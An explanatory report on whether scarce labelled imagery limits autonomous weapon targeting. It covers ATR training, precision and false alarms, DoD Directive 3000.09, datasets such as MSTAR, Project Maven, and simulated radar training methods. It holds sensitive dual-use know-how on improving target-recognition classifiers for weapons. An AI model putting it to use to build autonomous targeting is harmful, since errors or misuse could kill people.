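# Labelled data and autonomous targeting: is the shortage of training images still a barrier?

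## What does an autonomous weapon need labelled data for?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One that finds its targets with a camera, a thermal imager or an imaging radar needs software to pick out objects in the sensor data and identify what kind of target each one is. Engineers call this automatic target recognition, or ATR. Most current ATR software uses machine learning. Developers give a model many example images, each with a label that gives the right answer, such as a box around a vehicle with the word "tank". They then adjust the model until its output agrees with the labels.

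Armed forces have many sensors, but for years they had few labelled images of the things they might want to attack. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, described a scarcity of the varied, relevant, high-quality real-world datasets that military AI needs for training. Much of an attack does not rely on labelled data, which limits how much this scarcity mattered.

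### The steps of an attack

A small armed drone sent to destroy a tank somewhere along ten kilometres of road carries out its attack in six steps. Software can take over any of them separately.

Search means moving the sensor over the ground where a tank might be, which requires only a map and a flight pattern. Detection means noticing that a patch of the image holds an object worth a closer look. Simple rules are sometimes enough for this, because a running engine is hotter than a hedge and a moving truck changes the pixels from one frame to the next. Those rules don't work for a tank parked under branches with a cold engine, so developers train a detector on labelled examples for that case.

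Classification assigns the object to a type, such as tank, fuel truck or tractor. This step depends most heavily on labels, because people have to supply both the names of the types and the boundaries between them, which the pixels don't contain. Modern software often uses one model to detect and classify objects in a single pass, which is why people speak loosely of "detecting tanks".

Tracking follows the object from frame to frame while the drone and target both move. In the simplest version, the software takes the patch of image inside the box, looks for the best match in the next frame, and repeats. It does this the same way for any object, military or not. Many newer trackers are trained models too, but their training video can show pedestrians or footballs and need not include military vehicles.

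The decision to attack is then either made by a person or determined by rules that somebody set before launch, such as attacking objects of a certain type within a given area and hour if the classifier's score is high enough. These rules need no training data of their own, but they use the classifier's output, so its mistakes affect the decision. They also require information that a type label doesn't include. For example, Russia and Ukraine both operate the T-72, so a correct "T-72" label doesn't show whose tank it is.

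Terminal guidance, the automatic steering in the last stretch of flight, is a control problem. The drone has to keep the tracked object in the right part of the picture until impact, whatever the object is.

Labels therefore matter for detection and classification, and they reach the decision to attack when no person stands between the classifier and the warhead.

### How training uses a label

A frame of drone video, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, might show a tank by a tree line, a fuel truck on the road and a farm tractor in a field. The software receives it as about two million pixels, each stored as a few numbers. An annotator draws a tight rectangle around each vehicle and picks its type from a list. The tank's record might give the rectangle's left edge as 840, right edge as 910, top as 412 and bottom as 450, with the type "tank". The annotator labels the tractor too, because the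 model also has to be trained on vehicles that aren't tanks.

Supervised training, the standard method, then runs in a loop. The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the frame and puts out boxes of its own, each with a score for every type. A second formula, the loss, measures how far this output lies from the annotator's records. For the type, a common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer. If the model gives the tank a 0.3 chance of being a tank, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. The training program works out which way each weight would have to move to shrink the loss, moves all of them slightly, and goes on to the next frame. Written out for N frames x with labels y, training looks for weights w that make this average small:

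(1/N) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the model's output for frame i and L is the loss. The label yᵢ is the only term that specifies what the picture shows. Deng makes the same point, explaining that labels give the model the meaning of the data explicitly, whereas without them it would have to work out the meaning and might get it wrong.

A model learns the errors in its labels. A typical training program treats every unmarked area as background, so if an annotator misses a tank in the shadow of trees, training pushes the model to ignore tanks in shadow. The number of labels can also be misleading. Labelling one tank in forty seconds of video at 25 frames a second produces 1,000 labels, all from nearly the same angle and in the same light. A model can fit those perfectly and still fail to recognise a different tank. Developers therefore test a model on images they kept out of training,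 preferably from other flights and other places.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers measure how well such software performs. Calculating each one requires comparing the software's output with the correct answers, so testing needs labelled data just as training does.

- Recall = targets found ÷ (targets found + targets missed)
- Precision = targets found ÷ (targets found + false alarms)
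- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + non-targets correctly left alone)

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets. People often confuse this rate with precision.

Targeting software can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong about most of the objects it marks. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects in a day, of which 20 are tanks and 980 are tractors, trucks, sheds and wrecks. It correctly marks 18 of the 20 tanks, a recall of 90 percent, and wrongly marks 49 of the 980 other objects as tanks, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Its precision is 18/67, or about 27 percent, so nearly three out of four marked objects are not tanks. Precision is low because tanks are rare, and 5 percent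 of the 980 other objects is more than 90 percent of the 20 tanks.

The developer can raise the threshold, which is the score an object needs before the software marks it. If the software then marks 24 objects, 14 of them correctly, the false-alarm rate drops to about 1 percent and precision rises to 58 percent, but recall falls to 70 percent. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires a better model or a better sensor, and more or better labels are one way to improve the model.

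The harm a false alarm can do depends on whether an operator reviews it. If the software marks 67 objects and 49 are wrong, an operator loses some time discarding them, but an autonomous weapon with the same software and no further check has 49 wrong objects on its target list.

The false-alarm rate is hard to define for a full image because empty ground can be divided into any number of patches, so there is no natural count of non-targets. Developers of detectors therefore often report false alarms per image or per square kilometre, and these figures cannot be converted into the percentage above.

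### When the data no longer match the world

All these numbers hold for the images used to measure them, but they may not hold under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, the training images may show summer fields while the battlefield is covered in snow, crews may weld cages onto their turrets, or the drone maker may switch to a cheaper camera. The model still returns boxes and scores, often high ones, but the relation it learned in training between pixels and types no longer holds as well.

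Shift can also happen when tanks become more or less common, even if they look the same. In a test on 1,000 objects of which half are tanks, the software from the first case, with its recall of 90 percent and false-alarm rate of 5 percent, will find 450 tanks and raise 25 false alarms, a precision of 95 percent. On the road, where 2 percent of the objects are tanks, its precision is 27 percent again. A precision figure for a target recogniser is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common targets were in the test.

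*Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), a slide presentation from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes one version of this problem. When real images of a target are scarce, engineers can compute sensor images from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. A classifier trained on such synthetic data (examples made by simulation or by a generative model) does worse on real sensor data, because the computed images differ from the real ones in ways that affect its classifications. Gray called this mismatch a significant problem for the Pentagon. A shortage of labels is hard to separate from distribution shift, because the labelled examples a developer lacks are usually those of the right target, recorded by the right sensor in the right conditions, and any substitute introduces some shift.

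### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sets the U.S. distinction between autonomous weapons and other guided weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been dropped. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

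According to the Congressional Research Service, no international forum has agreed on a definition, and the American one is based on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. The January 2023 wording discussed here may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

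A drone whose operator picks the target is a semi-autonomous weapon, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A weapon can have recognition software on board and still be semi-autonomous. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones, time its fire and steer itself in, as long as the operator chooses the target.

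Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. Classifiers are trained on labelled frames to recognise these classes and types. A classifier can therefore identify an object as a tank, but not as one of the tanks the commander had in mind. If an operator launches a drone with the instruction to hit any tank in the area, the classifier selects the target, and the drone is autonomous under the directive's definition.

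The difference can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in summer 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to take cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

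The directive's wording also allows a weapon to fit both definitions, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The directive's review rules address this overlap by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from special senior approval only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

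Writers who define autonomy more strictly than the directive reach different conclusions about the same weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. By this it means a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike it. But the paper later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The directive requires only that a weapon select and attack targets, which it can do by quite crude means.

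### Weapons that need no labelled images

The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is the standard example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto what it finds, and its targets are radar transmitters. A radar works by sending out radio pulses, whose frequency and rhythm a receiver can measure. A weapon of this kind compares the signal with a stored description of the radars it is meant to attack and flies towards the source when they match. Just Security describes Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because no operator picks the particular radar.

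Harpy still depends on prior knowledge, because somebody had to find out how enemy radars transmit. But a short list of signal properties can be enough to identify a radar. A parked tank transmits no such signal, so an image classifier needs thousands of labelled frames to recognise one. The drawback of relying on signals is that Harpy cannot detect a radar that its crew has switched off, and the signal holds no information about who is standing next to the antenna.

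A target lock also needs no target labels, because the operator classifies the target. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the weapon towards it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked roughly like this. According to Just Security, operators flew the weapon themselves for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, in which it could pursue the selected target even after the data link failed.

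Whether a weapon selects its own targets and whether it needs labelled images are thus separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Needs labelled images of target types? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The weapon | No, it matches radar signals |
| Drone sent to attack any tank in an area | The weapon | Yes |
| Early Switchblade 600 | The operator | No, it follows the marked object |
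| Homing munition that recognises its target after launch | The operator, before launch | Usually |

The last row covers many weapons. It includes much of the Air Force laboratory's work on target acquisition for munitions, which Gray classed as semi-autonomous. So a lack of labels can hamper semi-autonomous weapons too.

In Ukraine, autonomous steering that doesn't require a drone to recognise its target has already made a large difference. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the war up to about the end of 2024, reports that autonomous navigation, which includes the last approach to the target, raised the share of drones that hit from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, so the figures should be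 treated as rough. The mechanism is still plausible, because jamming tends to cut the radio link in the last part of the flight, and a drone that can finish the approach alone no longer needs the link at that point.

### The claim to be tested

The remaining kind of weapon must recognise its targets from images, without a person to mark them or a signal to reveal them. The claim that a lack of labelled data held this weapon back can mean either that armed forces did not field it, or that they fielded it and it recognised targets badly. Deng reports that some parties to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had a worry of the second kind, fearing that too little training data would lead to unintended harm. A military willing to tolerate errors can field such weapons even without enough data to train them well.

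The best evidence that a shortage of labelled data limits autonomous targeting would be experiments in which developers add labelled examples of the target while keeping the sensor, processor and model fixed. Recall would have to rise, without more false alarms, on real images not used in training. The claim would also be stronger if weapons that recognise targets had appeared first where labelled combat footage first became plentiful, or if armies had said they delayed projects because they lacked such footage.

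Other obstacles could explain the same delay. Gray lists some that are unrelated to labels. A munition is expendable, so it carries cheap sensors and a weak processor, and it has seconds to minutes to find its target, while a reusable aircraft can take longer. The CSIS study of Ukraine attributes the lack of full autonomy there to immature technology in general, and mentions sensors that fail in harsh weather and difficulty following fast or camouflaged targets. It also found that Ukrainian firms deliberately train small models on small datasets, which is some evidence against the idea that a huge labelled archive is necessary. The claim would be much weaker if forces with abundant labels still kept a person in charge of every attack, or if models given a handful of labelled examples recognised targets about as well as models given many thousands.

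Some results will be harder to score. For example, if a recogniser trained on a million labelled summer frames fails in the first snow, it is short of labelled snow images despite having plenty of labelled data overall.

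## Why were military target datasets so hard to build?

Armed forces collect far more imagery than they can look at. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Allen (2017) described American analysts working around the clock to review a fraction of what one drone recorded, while most sensor data disappeared unseen. Armed forces were short of labelled images that suited a particular weapon, for several reasons.

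### Getting the images

Images of an adversary's tanks are hard to collect. An army can fly a camera around its own tanks, as a company can with a delivery van it wants a model to recognise, but it seldom gets hold of an adversary's. In peacetime, those mostly sit in garages or on training grounds that foreign drones can't fly over.

Photographs from the internet fill only part of the gap. For *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection* (2025), Jeong, Oh and colleagues, from a South Korean university and the arms maker LIG Nex1, gathered 774 real images from the web. These showed 1,781 objects in six classes as broad as "tank" and "soldier". The researchers also listed four earlier collections made with cameras or laser scanners. Three were closed to other researchers, and the fourth was available only on request.

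A collection can also go out of date. In a 2024 paper from the Dutch defence research institute TNO, *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues pointed out that data can run short even for a well-known vehicle once its owner upgrades, repaints or camouflages it, or sends it somewhere new.

Militaries have their own footage, but they keep much of it secret because it can reveal what a sensor can see and where it was flying. The secrecy also hinders their own staff. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel in which 65 percent of those on active duty said troops spent more time looking for the right data than using it. Only 13 percent of active-duty personnel and 32 percent of civilian staff said their agency had the systems to label data effectively. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure the archives, but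 Australia, Britain and Canada described similar divisions between departments in their 2021 defence data strategies.

Even the footage developers can get may come from the wrong angle or the wrong type of sensor. Drones fly to carry out missions, and the value of their video as training data is an afterthought. Deng gives the example of a drone that films from high altitude, whose steep views may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low. Changing the type of sensor makes a bigger difference. A camera records reflected light and a thermal imager records heat, so a tank that is dark green in one picture may be a bright patch around an engine in the other.

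Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) adds further complications. It builds a detailed image from many echoes as the radar moves, and works at night and through cloud. The echoes depend on the radar's frequency and on the ground around the vehicle. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that the echoes also change when the crew turns the turret, opens a door or removes a fuel tank.

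Radar images are expensive to collect even when nobody is hiding the vehicles. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) spent a year and a half building *ATRNet-STAR*, a radar dataset of 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck, in a project of China's National University of Defense Technology. A contractor flew a drone around the parked vehicles in five kinds of scene, mostly at night. Cost still limited the team to one view every 30 degrees in four of the scenes, and in two of those four the team recorded only 11 of the 40 types. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reports that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the real number is about 97,000.

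### Getting the labels

Most people can draw a box around a truck in a clear daytime photograph, but far fewer can tell one tank model from another in a grainy thermal image. SAR images are harder still because they show a vehicle as a speckled grey shape, with bright spots where the radar echo is strong. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can see the subtle differences between such images.

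Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using their deployment records, which showed where they had parked each vehicle, and ordinary photographs of the scene. An army that films an enemy column has no such records, so its analysts have to identify the vehicle types from the imagery itself or from other intelligence, and their mistakes go into the training data.

Labelling time is less of a problem than it seems. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) gives 15 to 40 seconds as the time it may take to trace one object's outline. At that speed, a million images with one vehicle each would take about 4,200 to 11,100 hours, or roughly two to six people working for a year. A defence ministry can afford that, but it may have more trouble recruiting people who can recognise the vehicles and have clearance to see the footage.

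### Counting the combinations

A developer who tries to plan a complete dataset soon arrives at very large numbers. Suppose the model has to recognise ten vehicle types from 36 directions (one every ten degrees) and five heights. The pictures should cover four seasons, three times of day and three states of cover, such as open ground, partly behind trees and under a net. The weapon comes in two versions, one with a camera and one with a thermal imager. The number of different cases is then

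10 × 36 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 129,600

Ten images of each case make about 1.3 million. If the developer also wants eight turret positions, the total passes ten million. Camus and colleagues call this a "combinatorial explosion" and consider it infeasible to capture with real measurements.

A dataset doesn't need to fill every cell of this grid, however. Some cells hardly matter, such as summer foliage in a winter campaign or an ordinary camera on a moonless night. More importantly, images in neighbouring cells look alike. A tank seen from 40 degrees looks much as it does from 50, so a model trained on one view will often recognise the other.

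Shaya used the Chinese radar set to measure how far this resemblance extends. The set has images from four depression angles (how far below the horizon the radar points). Shaya trained models at some angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Models trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on other images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

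Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. On images taken at 45 degrees, a model trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 percent, while one whose training images were split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64 percent. A developer with a limited budget is therefore better off collecting images close to the conditions the weapon will meet than collecting a few across the full range. The experiment can't show how small the gaps between angles need to be, because the dataset has no angles closer together than 15 degrees.

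Leaving the same cells empty for every vehicle type is also safer than leaving them empty for only a few. In another of Shaya's tests, 30 of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had none less than 45 degrees from it. Accuracy on those ten was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at the test angle. The model mislabelled 89.5 percent of the pictures of those ten types as one of the other 30. Shaya attributes this to the model treating the look of the angle itself as a clue to the type.

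Military collections are likely to be lopsided in this way, since an army can photograph its own vehicles from any position but can photograph an adversary's only by luck. Shaya used civilian vehicles and one kind of sensor, so the size of the effect may be different in military data. But if the pattern holds, a gap in the data can lead a system to misidentify a vehicle instead of labelling it "unknown".

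### Why each improvement costs more than the last

The other reason datasets had to be large is that additional examples bring less and less. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, working at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger samples of the same data. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

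error ≈ a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and b sets how fast the error falls. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply n by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration and not measured on military targets, halving the error takes 2^3.33, or about ten times the data. A model that gets 20 percent of its answers wrong after training on 10,000 images would then need about 100,000 images to reach 10 percent and about a million to reach 5 percent.

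The amount of extra data needed depends heavily on the exponent. Hestness and colleagues usually found values between 0.07 and 0.35 in real applications, and at 0.07 halving the error would take about 20,000 times the data. Easier tasks can have steeper curves. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports an exponent of about 0.62 for a set of plant pictures, at which about three times the data would halve the error. One reason the paper suggests is that plants of one class probably vary less than the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. By that reasoning, a model should need relatively few images to learn to recognise tanks photographed on one test range, and far more for tanks in a war, with cages, mud and branches on them.

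Developers can estimate b from small training runs, but a small error in the estimate can leave them well short of data. A project that assumes b is 0.3 will budget for ten times the data, but it will need sixteen times if the true value is 0.25.

Hestness and colleagues report that a better model mostly lowers a without changing b. When b is 0.3, cutting a by a fifth has about the same effect as doubling the dataset.

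The law doesn't hold for very small or very large training sets. With very few examples a model does little better than guess, and with very many its error stops falling, for instance because two vehicles look identical at the sensor's resolution. Hestness and colleagues drew their smaller training sets at random from the full one, so the law describes only the effect of adding more data of the same kind. It doesn't predict how a model will do on data that differ from its training data.

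Overhead imagery seems to behave similarly. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, a study from the American research organisation MITRE, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 to one million satellite scenes. The error followed a power law and was still falling at one million scenes, whereas enlarging the model from 86 million to 1.8 billion weights brought almost no improvement. The team labelled the scenes automatically by matching them with OpenStreetMap, a public map of roads, buildings and similar features. This method doesn't work for tanks, because no public map records their locations.

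### MSTAR, the set that everyone used

For three decades, much of the published research on radar target recognition has relied on one small collection. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced it in the 1990s for the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explained that the programme would advance recognisers that predict a target's radar signature from a model of the target. They warned that methods relying on measured examples could handle only the situations in their database. But researchers later used the public MSTAR images to train and test methods of that kind.

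The usual test uses images of ten vehicle types, mostly Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, which an airborne radar recorded from nearly every direction. Models train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, then classify 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, so the test images differ from the training images by two degrees in depression angle and very little else. Most of the public images come from the same grassland. In a grid like the one above, such a training set would fill about 360 of the 129,600 cells, because it covers ten types and 36 directions but only one version of everything else.

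Modern networks score about 99 percent on this test. Shaya reached 99.1 percent, then trained and tested the same network with the vehicles blanked out, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground around each image. The network still classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, when guessing would give 10 percent. The background reveals the vehicle type because the ground around each type looks alike in the training and test images. Shaya dates the first published warnings about this to 2004. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) traced part of the effect to the brightness of each vehicle relative to its surroundings, which is similar in both sets. Large models still used the background after the team varied that ratio.

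A network shown only the vehicles scored 98.5 percent, so the vehicles do contain enough information for recognition. A high score is therefore compatible with real recognition but can't prove it. The test also leaves out much of what a weapon would have to deal with. Each vehicle sits in the middle of its picture, so the model never has to find it. Every picture shows one of the ten types, so the score doesn't measure false alarms from tractors or sheds.

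Tests on the newer Chinese dataset show how far accuracy can fall on unfamiliar ground. Shaya trained a network on the dataset's two simple scenes, and it reached 96.8 percent accuracy on held-out images from those scenes. It scored 22.8 percent on the factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background in training and testing raised that to 30.8 percent, so misleading backgrounds explain only a small part of the drop. Trees and buildings that hide the vehicles or distort their radar echoes probably explain some of the rest. Even so, MSTAR remains in heavy use, including as the benchmark for models trained on simulated radar images. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies in the field still relied on it.

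### Project Maven

The first large American attempt to turn operational footage into training data began on April 26, 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). It created a team to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Work directed the team first to "organize a data-labeling effort" and acquire or develop the algorithms, then to secure the computing power and fit the software into existing military systems.

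Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, described the preparation at a conference that year. According to *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, a Department of Defense news article, the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object. The department had millions of hours of video, which analysts and engineers were sorting and cleaning. A commercial labelling company was to provide its services on three separate networks, classified and unclassified, so that the department's own staff could label the data.

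By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The Pentagon's ordinary computers were practically useless for training, so the team also built its own clusters of graphics processors. Allen put the price of the whole project at about $70 million. The team gave analysts early versions of the software while the labelling continued, and used their complaints to find mistakes in its approach. The first algorithms supported real missions in early December, just over six months after the project began.

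That speed counts against the idea that military labels were impossible to get. A rich military that already owned the video could produce a usable set within months once it made the work a priority. But Maven's problem was easier than a weapon designer's. American drones had been filming the same region for years, and analysts routinely counted cars and people. Those drones also flew higher than a small attack drone would. Maven's results went to human analysts, and Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

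### What specialists believed

Allen concluded in 2017 that every successor to Maven in the department would need a plan to acquire and label a large training set. In the following years, most specialists who wrote about the subject considered good data scarce. In *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel argued that the harsh and hostile conditions of war make it hard to collect complete and relevant data, and that autonomous systems would therefore fail in ways nobody could anticipate. Deng, also writing for UNIDIR, in 2023 blamed the shortage of good labelled data partly on a lack of hardware for collecting it. In 2024 Heslinga and colleagues blamed secrecy for the scarcity of historical and threat data, and in 2025 Jeong and colleagues said that the lack of military datasets was holding back recognition with cheap cameras.

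These statements show what people in the field believed more reliably than they show how many images existed. Several of them introduce work on synthetic data, whose value depends on real data being scarce. Camus and colleagues, who called simulation the only viable alternative, mostly work for the company that develops the two simulators they tested. Liu and colleagues, who had no such product to promote, also called large-scale radar collection prohibitively expensive, though they later built a large dataset. Publicly available research also excludes classified archives, so it may understate how much data the largest militaries already had.

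## Can simulated radar images replace measured ones?

Radar images of military vehicles are harder to collect and label than photographs but easier to simulate. A radar supplies its own illumination at a known frequency, so an engineer simulating an image doesn't have to guess at sunlight, haze or paint colours. The shape of a vehicle's metal surfaces determines most of its echo. The engineer also chooses which vehicle to put in the scene, so every image comes with a correct label.

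If simulated images worked as well as measured ones, a developer could train a recogniser for a tank that no friendly radar had ever recorded. Recognisers trained on simulated images now score almost 90 percent on measured images of ten vehicle types. How well that score predicts battlefield performance depends on where the engineers got their vehicle models and what the test images contain.

### From a 3D model to a radar image

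The calculation starts with a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, a mesh of small flat facets. The engineer assigns each facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects radio waves.

The program then works out where the waves go. In a common method called shooting and bouncing rays, it sends a dense bundle of rays from the radar's position and follows each one as it bounces between hull, turret and ground. At the last surface a ray hits, the program calculates how much of the wave returns to the radar. The length of the ray's path helps determine where the echo appears in the image.

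Echoes that land in the same pixel can strengthen or cancel each other, because a wave has crests and troughs. In simplified form, the strength of the pixel is

| Σ Aₙ × e^(−4πi Rₙ/λ) |

Here Aₙ is the strength of echo n, Rₙ is the distance from the radar to its reflector, and λ is the wavelength, about 3 centimetres for the radar that recorded MSTAR. If one of two equal reflectors is 0.75 centimetres farther away, its echo travels an extra 1.5 centimetres there and back, which is half a wavelength, and the two echoes cancel. If it is 1.5 centimetres farther away, the echoes reinforce each other. A slightly open hatch can therefore turn a bright spot into a dark one.

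This gives an ideal image, which the program blurs to match the real radar's resolution. It then adds random receiver noise and fills the surroundings with clutter, the grainy echo from grass or soil.

Programs differ in how they calculate the echoes. The French company Scalian has developed MOCEM for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years. MOCEM searches the mesh for the few shapes that dominate a vehicle's echo, such as flat plates and two- or three-sided corners, and applies a ready-made formula to each. Scalian's newer program, Salsa, traces rays and needs no list of shapes. Both programs approximate the physics. More exact programs are too slow to produce tens of thousands of images.

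### Why simulated images differ from measured ones

A computed image and a measured image of the same vehicle from the same angle are never quite alike. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article by the makers of a collection that pairs the two, attributes the difference partly to approximations in the simulated physics. The simulated ground is also flat and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and changing soil. The computer model of the vehicle also lacks dents, dirt and manufacturing variations.

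The computer model of a vehicle may also be wrong. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) compared 3D models from the internet with photographs of the vehicles in MSTAR. Their model of the D7 bulldozer was 25 centimetres too wide and had its blade raised, while the real one's blade rested on the ground. Their model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked a winch. They had also mistakenly modelled a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal.

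Some of these errors create echoes that the real vehicle doesn't produce. The rear spoilers on the model of the BTR-60, an armoured personnel carrier, were too high and formed a corner that reflected radar strongly. A network trained on such images may use the false echo to recognise a BTR-60, and then fail to recognise a real one.

Developers can't detect this from the training process. Camus and his co-authors found that networks which later did badly on measured images had trained smoothly on simulated ones. A developer therefore still needs some labelled measurements to find out whether the simulation was good enough.

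### SAMPLE and the first high scores

A team that included researchers from the US Air Force Research Laboratory published the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to help others study this gap. It pairs measured images of ten vehicle types from the MSTAR programme with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. The team corrected 3D models dating from the programme, then used photographs and notes from the radar measurements to set doors, hatches and other moving parts as they were when the vehicles were measured. The public version has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, and shows the vehicles only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees.

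Even with such careful matching, an ordinary network trained on the simulated images did much worse on the measured ones. Its accuracy was 64 percent, according to Camus and colleagues. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, closed most of the gap without using any measured images in training. They added general techniques that make a network less dependent on fine detail, such as putting random noise on the images, switching off random parts of the network during training and softening the labels. The best combination reached 91 percent, and averaging several networks raised accuracy to almost 95 percent.

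Camus and his co-authors objected that the test was too easy. The simulations used models of the exact vehicles in the test images. SAMPLE's makers had also shifted each measured image to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. The limited range of directions left out views from straight ahead and directly from the side, which may be the hardest.

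The French team repeated the test with the original, unshifted images and added other examples of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle with different equipment. The best score fell from 91 to 49 percent, but recovered to 66 percent when the team randomly shifted the simulated images during training. Part of the drop therefore came from the vehicle's position in the image, which is easy to fix, rather than from inaccurate vehicle models.

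### Training on imperfect models

The team then built a dataset closer to what an army might have. They simulated the radar accurately, because a weapon's developer knows its own sensor. For the vehicles they used the flawed internet models, one for each of MSTAR's ten types, and they did not try to reproduce the surroundings. When trained on these images and tested on MSTAR, Inkawhich's techniques scored at most 27 percent, or 54 percent with random shifts.

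A different training method, later named ADASCA, raised this to 75 percent. It relies mainly on domain randomisation, a technique from robotics. Each time a simulated image is used in training, the software changes the resolution, noise, clutter and position of the vehicle, and deletes some of the brightest spots. This is meant to make the training images varied enough that real ones fall within their range. ADASCA also uses adversarial training, which makes small changes to the pixels, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, so that the network depends less on any single detail.

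Randomisation helped more when the developer knew less about the real clutter. It added 25 percentage points over a fixed clutter level that was far from the truth, but only 7 over a fixed level close to MSTAR's real one. Adversarial training added another 16 points.

Camus and his co-authors argued that 75 percent was better than it looked, because models trained on measured images are also less accurate on unfamiliar examples of a vehicle. They trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on other T-72s with different equipment. Its accuracy on T-72s fell from 93 to 72 percent, while their simulation-trained models scored 77 percent on them. The comparison somewhat favours simulation, because the simulation-trained models used a larger network design and averaged ten networks, while the model trained on measured images was a single, smaller network of an older design.

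In their October 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They gave MOCEM and Salsa the same 3D models and materials and trained networks on the output of each. The training images showed the vehicles from every half degree around them, at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees. They again tested the networks on measured MSTAR images, taken at 15 degrees. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6 percent, and those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4 percent.

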